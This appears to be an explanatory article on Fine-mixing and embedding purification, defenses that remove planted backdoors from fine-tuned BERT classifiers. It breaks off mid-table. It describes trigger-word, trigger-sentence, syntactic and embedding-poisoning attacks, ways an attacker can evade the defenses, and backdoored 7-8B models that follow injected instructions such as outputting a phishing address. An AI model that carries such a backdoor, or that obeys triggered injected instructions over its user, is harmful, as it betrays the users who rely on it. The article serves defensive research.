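# Fine-mixing: removing backdoors by mixing fine-tuned weights with pre-trained weights

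## What is a backdoored language model, and what can someone who downloads one do about it?

Fine-mixing is a method for repairing a language model that may contain a backdoor, a hidden behavior that an attacker planted and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal. *Fine-mixing* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) proposed it for people who download a ready-made text classifier from a source they have no strong reason to trust. Most such classifiers begin as copies of a well-known public model that is still available, so the defender can reset some of the suspect model's weights to their public values and then briefly train the result on a few clean examples. A companion technique, embedding purification, resets the numbers that represent suspicious words.

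People commonly download models that others have trained. Hugging Face (2026), which hosts models for anyone to use, counted more than 2 million public models and 13 million users in 2025. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) had already warned that anyone who outsources training is trusting the trainer to be honest. They built image classifiers that scored well on the user's own tests but failed on inputs the attacker chose.

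### Weights, pre-training and fine-tuning

A neural network computes its output through a long series of arithmetic operations that use a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to bring the outputs closer to the right answers. At each step, the training procedure computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment for every weight. A weight that wasn't used to process the current examples has a gradient of zero, so it doesn't change.

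The Fine-mixing experiments use BERT, a language model from Google. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes its two training stages, pre-training and fine-tuning. Pre-training used about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. The model learned mainly by predicting words that the training procedure had blanked out, so no human had to label the text. This produced general-purpose pre-trained weights, 110 million of them in the base version. In fine-tuning, someone adds a small output layer to the pre-trained model and continues training on labeled examples of one task, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. Fine-tuning can change every weight. Devlin and colleagues report that it takes at most an hour on one of Google's specialized chips, or a few hours on a graphics card.

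BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it stores an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that it passes to the rest of the network when the token occurs in the input. The embeddings contain some 23 million weights in total, about a fifth of the model. Because the model uses a word's embedding only when that word occurs in the input, training on text without the word leaves its embedding almost unchanged.

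### The hidden rule

A backdoored classifier might accurately sort film reviews into positive and negative, except that it labels any review containing the string "cf" negative. Here "cf" is the trigger and "negative" is the attacker's target label. People rarely type "cf" in a film review by accident, so the owner can use the model for months without encountering this behavior, while the attacker can get any review labeled negative by adding those two letters.

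*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) carried out this kind of attack on BERT with the labels reversed, so that the trigger made the model classify a review as positive. One of the test sentences dismisses a film as lifeless. Inserting "cf" in the middle raised the model's confidence that the sentence was positive from 0.10% to 100%. A rare word makes a better trigger because a common one, such as "the", would set off the backdoor on unrelated inputs, where the owner would soon notice it, and later training would probably overwrite the association.

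Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. They add the trigger to some examples, give those examples the target label, and train the model on them together with ordinary ones. The model learns the task, but it also learns to predict the target label whenever the trigger is present.

Two numbers describe the outcome. Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs without a trigger that the model classifies correctly. A competent attacker keeps it high, because users will discard an inaccurate model. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs to which the model assigns the attacker's target label. Qi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Killer*, compute it only on inputs whose true label differs from the target. If the target is "negative", for example, the model may classify a negative review as negative whether or not the trigger has any effect.

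Even a classifier with no backdoor has an attack success rate above zero, because it gets some inputs wrong and some of those errors land on the target label. Kurita and colleagues measured a rate of 4.2% on a clean BERT with 92.9% clean accuracy. If a repaired two-way classifier is right nine times out of ten and its errors fall evenly on both classes, its attack success rate will be near 10% even with no backdoor left.

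### What the attacker and the defender each have

In Zhang and colleagues' scenario, the attacker fine-tunes the public BERT on a poisoned dataset for some task and releases the resulting classifier. The defender is a user who has downloaded it for the same task and suspects a backdoor but does not know the trigger. The defender also has the official pre-trained weights and a small set of clean labeled examples, 64 in most of the experiments. The defender wants a model that still does the task well but no longer reacts to the trigger.

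Zhang and colleagues assume that the defender lacks either the full dataset or the computing power needed to replace the suspect model by fine-tuning the official BERT. The second reason is weak for a model of BERT's size, which takes little compute to fine-tune, but the shortage of labeled data is a real obstacle. On SST-2, a standard collection of film-review sentences, BERT reaches 92.32% accuracy after fine-tuning on the full training set and 76.10% after fine-tuning on 64 examples. On QNLI, where the model must decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the accuracies are 91.56% and 49.95%, the latter no better than chance. The downloaded model is worth repairing because it contains task knowledge that the defender can't get any other way.

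The scenario also assumes that the official weights are clean. Zhang and colleagues base this on the reputation of publishers such as Google and Microsoft. That reputation is a reason to trust that the publisher didn't deliberately tamper with the weights, but a much weaker reason to trust the text used in pre-training. Davies and Gal (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, reported that as few as 250 malicious documents can backdoor a language model. The number did not grow between a model of 600 million parameters and one of 13 billion, although the larger model trained on over 20 times as much data. If the base model had been backdoored this way, copying weights back from it would offer no protection. Kurita and colleagues suggest that an attacker could also set up a fake mirror of a standard set of weights, which a defender can avoid by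 downloading from the official repository.

### The attacks

The attacks that Fine-mixing has to face differ in what the trigger is and in how the attacker gets the backdoor into the weights.

A trigger-word attack inserts a rare string like "cf" somewhere in the text, while a trigger-sentence attack inserts a whole sentence of ordinary words, none of which is suspicious on its own. Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, used a remark about having watched a 3D movie last weekend, which fits almost anywhere in a film review. Their attack on an LSTM, an older type of language network, succeeded about 95% of the time with only 1% of the training data poisoned.

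A syntactic trigger is a sentence pattern rather than a fixed piece of text. Qi and colleagues rephrased inputs to follow a pattern that was rare in the training data, one opening with a subordinate clause. For example, a sentence saying that there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer becomes "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure." The new sentence is grammatical and keeps the original meaning, but its pattern alone activates the backdoor, with a success rate close to 100%. Defenses that look for odd words and delete them miss this trigger because it doesn't depend on any particular word.

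Other attacks modify the embedding table. *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced embedding poisoning, in which the attacker changes only the trigger word's embedding, which is 768 of the model's 110 million parameters. Predictions on text without the trigger stay exactly the same, so no test on ordinary inputs can reveal the change. The attacker doesn't need data from the task, because general text is enough.

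Kurita and colleagues introduced embedding surgery as an attack on pre-trained weights, designed to survive whatever fine-tuning the victim did afterwards. Before the poisoned training starts, the attacker gives the trigger word an embedding averaged from words already associated with the target label, such as "great" and "amazing" for positive sentiment, so the model has little left to learn about the trigger. Zhang and colleagues use the technique for classifiers that the attacker has already fine-tuned.

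Finally, an attacker can start from a clean model that already does the task and add the backdoor, or start from the base model and train the task and the backdoor together. An attacker can combine the second method, called a from-scratch attack, with a trigger word, a trigger sentence or embedding surgery.

This list is still reasonably current, though Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, add triggers that consist of a topic, a writing style, punctuation or a pattern spread over several turns of a conversation. Researchers still usually test defenses on the older types. For example, *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (November 2026) evaluates its defense on rare tokens, a fixed phrase and the syntactic trigger of Qi and colleagues.

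### Two earlier repairs

The obvious defense for someone with a suspect model and some clean data is to fine-tune the model on that data, which should strengthen its performance on the real task and weaken the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues credit this defense to *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019), by Yuanshun Yao and colleagues, although *Fine-Pruning* (2018), by Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, had already tested it on image and speech recognition.

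Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning does not reliably remove backdoors. It removed one from a face recognizer completely, but only reduced the attack success rate from 77% to 43.5% on a speech recognizer and from 99.1% to 92.1% on a traffic-sign detector. They traced the failures to neurons, the small units within a network, that activate only when the trigger appears. Clean training data never activates these neurons, so their gradients are zero or close to it and fine-tuning barely changes them.

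In language models, the same problem occurs in the embedding table. In the version of SST-2 that Qi and colleagues used, sentences average about 19 words, so 64 of them contain at most about 1,200 different words, out of a vocabulary of 30,000. The chance that "cf" is among them is negligible, so training barely corrects its embedding, however long the defender continues. Kurita and colleagues chose rare words as triggers for this reason.

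Liu and colleagues proposed fine-pruning, which removes the silent neurons. The defender runs clean inputs through the network, records how active each neuron is, and deletes neurons, starting with the least active, until accuracy begins to drop. The defender then fine-tunes the network to restore the lost accuracy. This reduced the attack success rate to 2% on the speech recognizer and 28.8% on the traffic-sign detector. The combination also worked against a simulated attacker who expects pruning and puts the backdoor in neurons that the real task uses. Pruning misses those neurons, but clean data activates them, so fine-tuning can correct them.

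All of those networks were convolutional, a design common in image recognition, and Liu and colleagues said they could not be sure that the defense would carry over to other designs. The version that Zhang and colleagues test on BERT works on individual weights. It sets a portion of them to zero and then fine-tunes the whole model, including the zeroed weights. (Their description has the weights with the larger absolute values going to zero. Pruning normally removes the small ones, and a later passage in the same paper describes fine-pruning as removing the unimportant weights, so this looks like a slip of wording. If it was not, the comparison was harder on fine-pruning than it should have been.)

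A weight in a fine-tuned BERT comes mostly from pre-training, with a comparatively small adjustment for the task. Setting it to zero erases both the adjustment, which may carry part of the backdoor, and the pre-trained value. Sixty-four labeled sentences are too few to restore what the model learned from billions of words in pre-training. Zeroing only a few weights therefore risks keeping the backdoor, but zeroing many loses the accuracy that made the model useful.

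### Going back to the original weights

Zhang and colleagues observed that earlier defenses had not used BERT's original pre-trained weights, which anyone can download for free. A defender can erase the attacker's change to a weight by resetting it to its pre-trained value, and the model keeps its general knowledge of language. Fine-mixing resets a random share of the weights in this way before fine-tuning the model on clean data.

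Zhang and colleagues attribute the idea of mixing two models' weights in this way to Lee, Cho and Kang (2019), who introduced it in *Mixout* for a purpose unrelated to security. They were concerned that fine-tuning the large version of BERT, which has 340 million weights, sometimes failed on small datasets and left a model that did no better than chance. Dropout, a standard safeguard in training, switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Switching off a neuron amounts to setting its outgoing weights to zero for that step. Mixout instead sets those weights to their pre-trained values for the step.

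Lee and colleagues showed why this should steady the training. Let L be the loss (the error that training tries to reduce), w the current weights, u the pre-trained weights and p the probability of a swap. Then

average loss of the mixed model ≥ L(w) + [m·p / 2(1 − p)] · ‖w − u‖²

where m is a positive constant that depends on how sharply the loss curves. The last term grows with the squared distance between w and u, so pushing the left side down tends to keep the model close to its pre-trained state, and more strongly as p approaches 1. The proof requires a bowl-shaped loss, which neural networks do not have, so for BERT the inequality is a motivation and the evidence has to come from experiments. On four small language tasks, Mixout produced fewer failed runs and higher average scores. Lee and colleagues also name a precursor, a 2017 technique for machine translation called tuneout, which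 they class as a special case of their own.

Mixout makes a new swap of weights at every step while the user trains a model, whereas Fine-mixing swaps weights once, in a model that somebody else has finished training. Both swap in pre-trained weights instead of zeros, for much the same reason. Lee and colleagues noted that pre-trained weights are often far from zero, so dropout pulls a model away from what it learned in pre-training. Fine-pruning does this to BERT more drastically, because it sets weights to zero outright and then has only 64 examples with which to restore them.

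## How do weight mixing and embedding purification work?

Fine-mixing starts from two complete sets of weights, the public BERT's and the suspect classifier's, and combines them position by position. Zhang and colleagues write this step as

w_mix = w_pre ⊙ (1 − m) + w_backdoored ⊙ m

Here w_pre lists the pre-trained weights, and w_backdoored lists the suspect model's weights in the same order. The mask m is a list of zeros and ones of the same length, and ⊙ stands for multiplication position by position. The mixed model keeps the suspect weight where the mask has a one and returns to the pre-trained weight where it has a zero. The share of ones is the reserve ratio, ρ. In random mixing, the standard form of the method, the defender places the ones at random.

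The formula returns the suspect model unchanged when ρ = 1 and the original BERT when ρ = 0. One sentence in the paper mistakenly describes a higher ρ as removing more of the backdoor and reducing accuracy more, but the formula and the paper's own experiments contradict it. *Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up with the same first author, also contradicts it, since a higher ρ there keeps more of the fine-tuned weights.

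For a classifier trained on SST-2 with a trigger word, Zhang and colleagues chose ρ = 0.1. Embedding purification (E-PUR) handles the word embeddings separately, so ρ applies only to the other weights, about 86 million in BERT. The mixed model keeps roughly 8.6 million of these from the suspect classifier and resets the remaining 77 million to their pre-trained values.

The public BERT has no weights to mix into the small output layer, a problem Lee and colleagues also faced with Mixout. Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they handle this layer. It has only about 1,500 weights in a two-way classifier, and the next step can adjust all of them.

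The next step is ordinary fine-tuning on the clean examples for 640 iterations. If each iteration uses eight examples, as in the paper's other training on sentiment tasks, the model goes through the 64 examples 80 times. The repaired SST-2 classifier reaches 89.45% clean accuracy, compared with 76.10% for BERT fine-tuned on only 64 examples. The tenth of the weights kept from the suspect model, together with most of its word embeddings, evidently preserves much of what it had learned about film reviews.

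### What each step contributes

Zhang and colleagues also tried mixing without fine-tuning, again on SST-2 with a trigger word. At a ρ of about 0.3, mixing alone removed the backdoor but ruined the model's clean accuracy. Adding fine-tuning restored accuracy, and the backdoor did not come back. Fine-tuning alone kept accuracy high but did not remove the backdoor.

This is probably because mixing damages both the task and the backdoor, since the random mask selects weights without regard to which of the two they support. Fine-tuning on clean examples then trains the model on the task but not on responding to the trigger, so only the task recovers. A low attack success rate after mixing alone is slightly weaker evidence of backdoor removal than it looks, because a broken classifier that gives nearly every input the non-target label would also have a low rate. The result after fine-tuning is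 more convincing because the model works again by then.

The defender doesn't need to choose weights at random to weaken the backdoor. In the 2023 follow-up, Zhang and colleagues tested a "soft" version that keeps a fraction ρ of every weight's change, whereas random mixing keeps the whole change in a fraction ρ of the weights. On average, the two versions move the model equally far back towards BERT. They left nearly the same attack success rate, 35.9% for the soft version and 36.5% for random mixing, averaged over four datasets, two attacks and two models. The effect of both versions seems to depend on how much of the total change the defender undoes.

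### Choosing the reserve ratio

A lower ρ removes more of the backdoor but also more of what the model learned about the task, so the defender wants the lowest value that leaves a usable model. Zhang and colleagues set a minimum clean accuracy and try values of ρ in rising order: 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, and then in steps of 0.05. For each value, they mix the weights, fine-tune the result and measure its clean accuracy, stopping at the first value that meets the minimum. None of these steps requires knowing the trigger. Reaching 0.1 takes five attempts, or 3,200 fine-tuning iterations.

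The procedure needs more labeled data than the 64 training examples, because Zhang and colleagues measure accuracy on a separate clean validation set. For SST-2 this set has 872 sentences. Someone with all 936 labeled sentences could fine-tune the public BERT on most of them, and would probably do much better than with 64. A smaller validation set would make the scenario more realistic but the choice of ρ less reliable. With 100 sentences and a true accuracy of 89%, measured accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points, as large as the total loss of accuracy that Zhang and colleagues were willing to accept on sentiment tasks. They also report final accuracy on the validation set, which makes the repaired models look slightly better than they are.

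Setting the threshold requires some outside knowledge. For SST-2 it is 89%, about 3 points below what BERT achieves with the full training set, which is data the defender doesn't have. The 2023 follow-up has a more practical rule that allows a fixed drop from the suspect model's own accuracy, 5 points for single-text tasks and 10 for sentence-pair tasks. Attackers keep that accuracy high, so it is a reasonable reference point.

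On the sentence-pair tasks, the original paper lowers the threshold to 80%, partly because backdoors survived every defense at thresholds such as 85%. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell that 85% is too strict because, unlike a researcher who planted the backdoor, they can't measure the attack success rate.

### Selective mixing

Selective mixing, which the paper calls Fine-mixing (Sel), takes into account how far each weight moved during the attacker's fine-tuning, which random mixing ignores. It ranks the weights by the absolute difference between their suspect and pre-trained values, keeps the fraction ρ with the largest differences and resets the rest to their pre-trained values. The idea comes from pruning, which tries to keep the most important weights. A weight that changed a lot during fine-tuning probably matters for the task.

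Selective mixing preserves accuracy while keeping fewer fine-tuned weights than random mixing. On SST-2 with a trigger word, it passed the accuracy threshold at ρ = 0.02, or about 1.7 million weights, while random mixing needed ρ = 0.1. But the attacker's fine-tuning also taught the model the backdoor, so some of the largest weight changes may encode the backdoor. The selection rule is also predictable, so an attacker can try to put the backdoor into weights that the defender will keep.

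Random mixing gave better results overall, and Zhang and colleagues also conjecture that this is because the search for ρ is more likely to land on a good value with random mixing. On SST-2, random mixing removed the backdoor with an acceptable loss of accuracy for ρ between 0.05 and 0.3, while selective mixing did so only between 0.01 and 0.05. Six of the values they try fall in the wider range and three in the narrower one.

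### Embedding purification

Mixing and fine-tuning can both fail to remove a backdoor in the trigger word's embedding. At ρ = 0.1, a random mask that covered the embeddings would still keep about 77 of the 768 numbers in the trigger's embedding, and an attacker who edits the embedding directly can make those numbers large. Fine-tuning on 64 clean sentences would leave them almost unchanged. Resetting the whole embedding table would remove the backdoor, but it would also discard everything the suspect model had learned about individual words.

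E-PUR resets only the embeddings that look suspicious. For each word in the vocabulary it computes

score = ‖δ‖ / log(max(f, 20))

where δ is the difference between the word's suspect and pre-trained embeddings, ‖δ‖ is the length of that difference (the square root of the sum of its 768 squared entries), and f is the number of times the word occurs in a large collection of normal text. The logarithm is the natural one. The defender resets the 200 words with the highest scores to their pre-trained embeddings and leaves the others as they are.

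Dividing by log f corrects for word frequency, since the embeddings of common words move a long way in any fine-tuning. A large movement is suspicious in a word that should be rare in the training data. The floor of 20 on f keeps the score from becoming extremely large or undefined for the rarest words, since the logarithm of 1 is zero.

The 200 words make up less than 1% of BERT's vocabulary, so wrongly flagging harmless words does little damage. Zhang and colleagues got similar results with 100 words, and saw a slight loss of accuracy only with more than 1,000. The defender therefore doesn't have to decide whether a word is a trigger, or whether the model has a backdoor at all.

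Other researchers had proposed finding trigger words by their effect on the model's output. Yang and colleagues suggested inserting every rare word in the vocabulary into a few clean sentences and looking for one that makes the model put them all in the same class. Kurita and colleagues ran a similar test on every word and plotted how often each one flipped the label against its frequency. On SST-2, the triggers flipped the label clearly more often than other rare words. These methods test the behavior the defender cares about, but they require running the model on a set of sentences for each word, perhaps two million times for 30,000 words and 64 sentences. E-PUR only has to subtract one table of embeddings from another.

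### The random-walk argument

Zhang and colleagues justify the logarithm with a result from Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, who studied how far a network's weights travel from their starting point during training. They picture the weights as a particle wandering over a rough landscape whose height is the loss. To travel a distance d, the particle has to cross barriers whose height grows as d^(α/2), where α describes how the landscape varies with distance. The time needed to cross a barrier grows exponentially with its height, so t ~ exp(d^(α/2)), which gives

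d ~ (log t)^(2/α)

When Hoffer and colleagues trained image classifiers, the distance grew in proportion to log t, which corresponds to α = 2. On a flat landscape, the particle's distance would grow much faster, in proportion to √t.

Zhang and colleagues apply this law to each word's embedding separately. They take the number of steps to be f′, the number of times the word occurs in the attacker's training data, so ‖δ‖ is roughly proportional to log f′. They assume that ordinary words make up about the same share of that data as of normal text, so f′ ≈ C·f for some constant C. For these words, ‖δ‖ therefore grows roughly as log f, and dividing by log f gives them similar scores. The attacker has inserted the trigger thousands of times, so its f′ is far larger than C·f and its score should stand out. This is the paper's Proposition 1. If the attacker also edited the trigger's embedding before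 training, for example by embedding surgery, that change adds to ‖δ‖ and raises the score further.

### Does the argument hold up?

The paper gives enough detail to estimate the trigger's E-PUR score roughly. In the SST-2 attack, the attacker trains for 5,000 iterations in batches of eight and poisons half the examples, so the trigger occurs about 20,000 times. If an embedding moves by c·log(number of updates), ignoring the constant C, an ordinary word has a score of about c. The trigger moves by c·log 20,000 ≈ 9.9c. If it occurs at most 20 times in normal text, E-PUR divides this by log 20 ≈ 3.0, which gives a score about 3.3 times that of an ordinary word. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.4353 for the trigger and less than 0.1 for the other words, a ratio of more than 4.

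The prediction is of the right size, but several of the steps behind it are loose:

- **The number of updates.** An iteration updates an embedding once, however many of its eight examples contain the word. The trigger therefore gets about 5,000 updates, and the predicted ratio falls from 3.3 to 2.8.
- **The trigger's frequency.** Zhang and colleagues take their word counts from Kurita and colleagues, who report only that "cf" and the other triggers occur fewer than 5,000 times in a large collection of books. If the true count were close to 5,000, E-PUR would divide by 8.5 and the predicted ratio would be only 1.2.
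- **The proof.** Proposition 1 assumes that f′ is much larger than C·f and concludes that the trigger's score is much larger than other scores. Logarithms shrink such gaps. A thousandfold difference in frequency, from 20 to 20,000, becomes a factor of 3.3.
- **The law itself.** Hoffer and colleagues measured the distance traveled by all the weights of a network together, early in training from a random start. They didn't study single embeddings in a pre-trained language model, and they used a different training algorithm.

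Other work also treats the logarithmic law with caution. *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018), a review, calls it a conjecture. *The Limit of the Batch Size* (2020) finds it well supported in the original experiments but questions whether it holds for very large batches, partly because limited data becomes repetitive and the landscape is then no longer random. The attacker's batches are small, but a similar concern applies to the trigger. Thousands of poisoned examples all push its embedding towards the same label, so its path is not much like a random walk. The 2023 follow-up drops the logarithm and models fine-tuning as ordinary diffusion, in which the typical distance grows as √t.

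However, E-PUR can work without the law, as long as a rare word has moved as far as a very common one. The word "the" occurs in nearly every batch, so its embedding gets about as many updates as the trigger's. Suppose the two embeddings move equally far. In a collection of several hundred million words, "the" occurs tens of millions of times, so E-PUR divides its movement by about 17. If the trigger is rare enough, E-PUR divides its movement by only 3, which makes the trigger's score almost six times as high.

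The correction for frequency is hardly necessary for embedding poisoning. The 2023 follow-up ranked all of a model's weights by the size of their change alone, and about 95% of the poisoned ones were in the top 1%. An attacker who knows about E-PUR can try to limit how much the trigger's embedding changes by penalizing those changes during training.

The signal is much weaker when the trigger consists of common words. Zhang and colleagues' trigger sentence is "I watched this 3d movie", and most of its words are frequent in both normal text and film reviews. If a word occurs a million times in normal text and would occur 1,000 times in the attacker's data without poisoning, adding it to 20,000 examples raises log f′ from 6.9 to about 10. By the logarithmic law, its score then rises by a factor of only 1.4. Harmless words can easily match that, because "film" and "movie" are also far more common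 in reviews than in books. A syntactic trigger needs no particular word, so it may be even harder for E-PUR to detect.

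## How well does Fine-mixing remove backdoors, and when does it fail?

Fine-mixing works best on review classification, where it removed most of the backdoors tested. Zhang and colleagues attacked BERT in seven ways on each of three datasets, SST-2, IMDB (longer film reviews) and Amazon (product reviews). Before the repair, every attack had a success rate of 100%. Random mixing with E-PUR, using 64 clean examples, reduced the average success rate to 16.6%, 17.9% and 12.0% respectively and lowered accuracy by about 2 points. With selective mixing, the average was 23% to 25%. Under the same accuracy requirement, fine-tuning and fine-pruning left it above 99% on every dataset.

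Attack success rate after random mixing with E-PUR:

| Attack | SST-2 | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger word | 14.2% | 9.1% | 19.2% |
| Trigger word, from scratch | 22.8% | 66.2% | 21.1% |
| Embedding poisoning | 14.3% | 7.3% | 5.9% |
| Embedding surgery | 14.6% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Embedding surgery, from scratch | 13.1% | 7.1% | 7.2% |
| Trigger sentence | 17.8% | 9.5% | 13.5% |
| Trigger sentence, from scratch | 17.8% | 18.5% | 10.9% |

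Many of these rates are close to what a clean model's ordinary errors would produce. On SST-2, the 14.2% for the ordinary trigger word is 63 of the 444 positive sentences in the validation set. A clean model with the same 89.45% accuracy would mislabel about 47 of them if its errors fell evenly on both classes, so the trigger may account for only about 16. On IMDB, most of the rates are about the same as the repaired models' ordinary error rate of 8% or 9%. The Amazon models mislabel only about 6% of reviews, but the two plain trigger-word attacks still succeeded about 20% of the time, so part of those backdoors probably survived. The comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues don't report how a clean BERT responds to the same triggers.

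The one clear failure is the from-scratch trigger word attack on IMDB, which still succeeds 66.2% of the time. Without it, the IMDB average would be 9.9%. The search for ρ probably explains much of this failure. Reaching 91% accuracy on that model required ρ = 0.5, which keeps half of the attacker's non-embedding weights, whereas ρ = 0.2 was enough when the attacker had started from a clean classifier. Embedding surgery from scratch also needed ρ = 0.5 on IMDB, but that backdoor depends heavily on the trigger's embedding, which E-PUR can reset at any ρ.

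Fine-pruning lowers attack success more if the defender accepts a less accurate model. For the SST-2 trigger word, it left attack success at 100% with a minimum accuracy of 85%, but at 21.9% with a minimum of 80%. Under the 80% minimum, random mixing left attack success at 16.2% and kept 84.6% accuracy. A defender who would accept 80% accuracy has little reason to repair the suspect model, because fine-tuning the public BERT on the same 64 examples gives 76.1% accuracy and uses nothing from the attacker.

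### How much of this is due to E-PUR?

The main comparison is a little unfair to the older defenses, because in it Zhang and colleagues combined only Fine-mixing with E-PUR. When they added E-PUR to fine-pruning on SST-2, the average attack success rate fell from 100% to 62.0%. The whole drop came from the three attacks that edit the trigger's embedding directly, and the other four still succeeded every time. Random mixing without E-PUR left an average of about 25%, so mixing accounts for most of the reduction achieved by Fine-mixing with E-PUR.

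E-PUR made the largest difference against embedding poisoning. It reduced the attack success rate from 44.6% to 14.3% with random mixing, and from 100% to 13.6% with selective mixing. The 100% rate without E-PUR makes sense because embedding poisoning changes only the trigger's embedding, and selective mixing keeps the weights that changed most.

E-PUR also reduced the attack success rate for the trigger sentence, from 37.6% to 17.8%, even though it is poorly suited to detecting the sentence's common words. The effect may be indirect. E-PUR keeps nearly all of the suspect model's word embeddings, which preserves accuracy, so the search for ρ can stop at a lower value. For the trigger sentence, the search stopped at 0.2 with E-PUR and 0.3 without it. For the from-scratch version, it stopped at 0.3 both times, and the attack success rate hardly changed (17.8% and 20.5%).

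### Comparison with input filters

Other defenses look for triggers in the input instead of changing the weights. ONION deletes words that make a sentence less fluent. STRIP and RAP alter the input and check whether the model's prediction is suspiciously stable. Zhang and colleagues compared all three with random mixing on SST-2 against ten attacks, including the syntactic trigger and two attacks designed to be harder to detect or remove. The average attack success rate was 16.9% with random mixing, 35.1% with STRIP, 36.3% with RAP and 52.3% with ONION.

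The gap is widest for the syntactic trigger, which has no odd word for a filter to delete. The filters left attack success at 93% to 98%, fine-pruning left it at 96.6%, and random mixing left it at 22.1%. The backdoor may not cause all of that 22.1%, since rephrasing a sentence to fit the trigger's syntax can blur its sentiment and mislead a clean model too.

Filters are competitive against rare trigger words. ONION left an attack success rate of about 11% on the two additional attacks, which both used a trigger word, while random mixing left about 16%. STRIP also left 11% on the ordinary trigger word, but it reduced accuracy to 75.1%. A filter has to check every input, whereas Fine-mixing repairs the model once.

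### Sentence pairs and small datasets

Fine-mixing was much less reliable on tasks that compare two texts. Zhang and colleagues tested it on QNLI and on QQP, in which the model decides whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. Although they lowered the minimum accuracy to 80%, the ordinary trigger word still succeeded 56.9% of the time on QQP and 21.8% on QNLI after the repair. The from-scratch trigger sentence was the hardest case, still succeeding 88.7% of the time on QQP and 86.0% on QNLI after random mixing with 64 clean examples.

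More clean data helped considerably. The table shows results for the from-scratch trigger sentence and, for comparison, the accuracy of the public BERT after fine-tuning on the same clean examples.

| Task | Clean examples | Accuracy, public BERT | Accuracy, repaired model | Attack success, repaired model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 64 | 65.0% | 82.4% | 88.7% |
| QQP | 128 | 69.8% | 80.6% | 46.3% |
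| QQP | 256 | 73.4% | 81.1% | 41.1% |
| QQP | 512 | 77.2% | 80.3% | 37.8% |
| QNLI | 64 | 50.0% | 84.3% | 86.0% |
| QNLI | 128 | 67.3% | 82.5% | 77.2% |
| QNLI | 256 | 70.1% | 81.9% | 60.7% |
| QNLI | 512 | 75.2% | 80.3% | 21.9% |

The extra data probably helps mainly by allowing a lower ρ. The search stopped at 0.4 on QQP and 0.3 on QNLI with 64 examples, but at 0.1 on both with 512, so the repaired models kept far fewer of the attacker's weights. The 21.9% on QNLI is about what a clean classifier with 80% accuracy would score.

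But the same data also gives the defender less reason to keep the suspect model. With 512 examples, a defender who starts again from the public BERT gets within 3 points of the repaired model on QQP and 5 points on QNLI, and avoids the attacker's backdoor. On QQP, 3 points of accuracy seem too little to justify using a model that still gives the attacker's output on more than a third of triggered inputs.

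With very little data, Fine-mixing fails even on SST-2. Zhang and colleagues found that 8 or 16 examples were too few to remove the trigger-word backdoor, and accuracy also dropped sharply. In the 2023 follow-up, they gave the defender eight examples per class and averaged the results over four datasets. After random mixing, attacks on BERT still succeeded 39.8% of the time with trigger words and 52.1% with trigger sentences. The rates were lower on RoBERTa, a later model with a similar design, at 18.1% and 36.0%, but the trigger sentence still succeeded 84.1% of the time on QQP.

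### Attackers who expect the defense

Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who uses a trigger word but tries to evade E-PUR by penalizing changes to the word's embedding. After random mixing, the attack success rate was 21.9% on SST-2, up from 14.2% for the ordinary attack, and 32.5% on QNLI, up from 21.8%. Selective mixing did much worse, with the attack still succeeding about 60% of the time on both datasets.

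The increases for random mixing are hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues also raised the minimum accuracy, from 89% to 90% on SST-2 and from 80% to 85% on QNLI. A higher minimum tends to make the defender keep more of the attacker's weights, which could alone raise the attack success rate. The comparison between random and selective mixing is more reliable, since both had to meet the same minimum.

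The attack targets E-PUR, and Zhang and colleagues did not test an attacker who plans for the mixing step. They argue that random mixing should still work against such an attacker, who can't know which weights the defender will keep. The argument is good against an attacker who tries to guess those weights, but it doesn't rule out a backdoor that survives most random selections. Researchers have since designed backdoors to survive or exploit the merging of several models' weights, so an attacker who plans for mixing is realistic.

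The 2023 follow-up tested random mixing against three more attacks, all of which try to limit how much the backdoor changes the model or its behavior on clean inputs. Elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes to weights that matter for what the model already does, neural network surgery changes only a few weights, and logit anchoring keeps the model's outputs on clean text close to those of a clean model. After random mixing, the attack success rate was 27.4% for elastic weight consolidation, 32.8% for neural network surgery and 20.0% for logit anchoring, compared with 28.9% for an ordinary trigger word, so none was much harder to remove than the ordinary attack. However, these attacks are a weak test of mixing, because Zhang and colleagues chose them to evade the follow-up's method of finding poisoned weights.

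### Larger models

Two later studies applied versions of Fine-mixing to models with seven or eight billion parameters, roughly 70 times as many as BERT, and got opposite results.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, combined a backdoor with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in text that the model will read, such as a web page. They trained three pre-trained models on 100,000 instruction-following examples, 2% of which they had poisoned. The models then followed any instruction enclosed by the trigger and ignored the user's request. In one test, the injected instruction was to write an advertisement for Amazon, and in another it was to output a phishing address. Before the repair, both attacks succeeded on every test input.

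Fine-mixing left the advertisement attack at 92.4% on Qwen2-7B, 90.6% on Mistral-7B and 50.2% on Llama3-8B. It worked better against the phishing attack, and removed it completely from Llama3-8B. But these models often obey injected instructions even without a trigger, which makes the results harder to read:

| Test | Model | After Fine-mixing, with trigger | Before Fine-mixing, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
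| Advertisement | Qwen2-7B | 92.4% | 43.4% |
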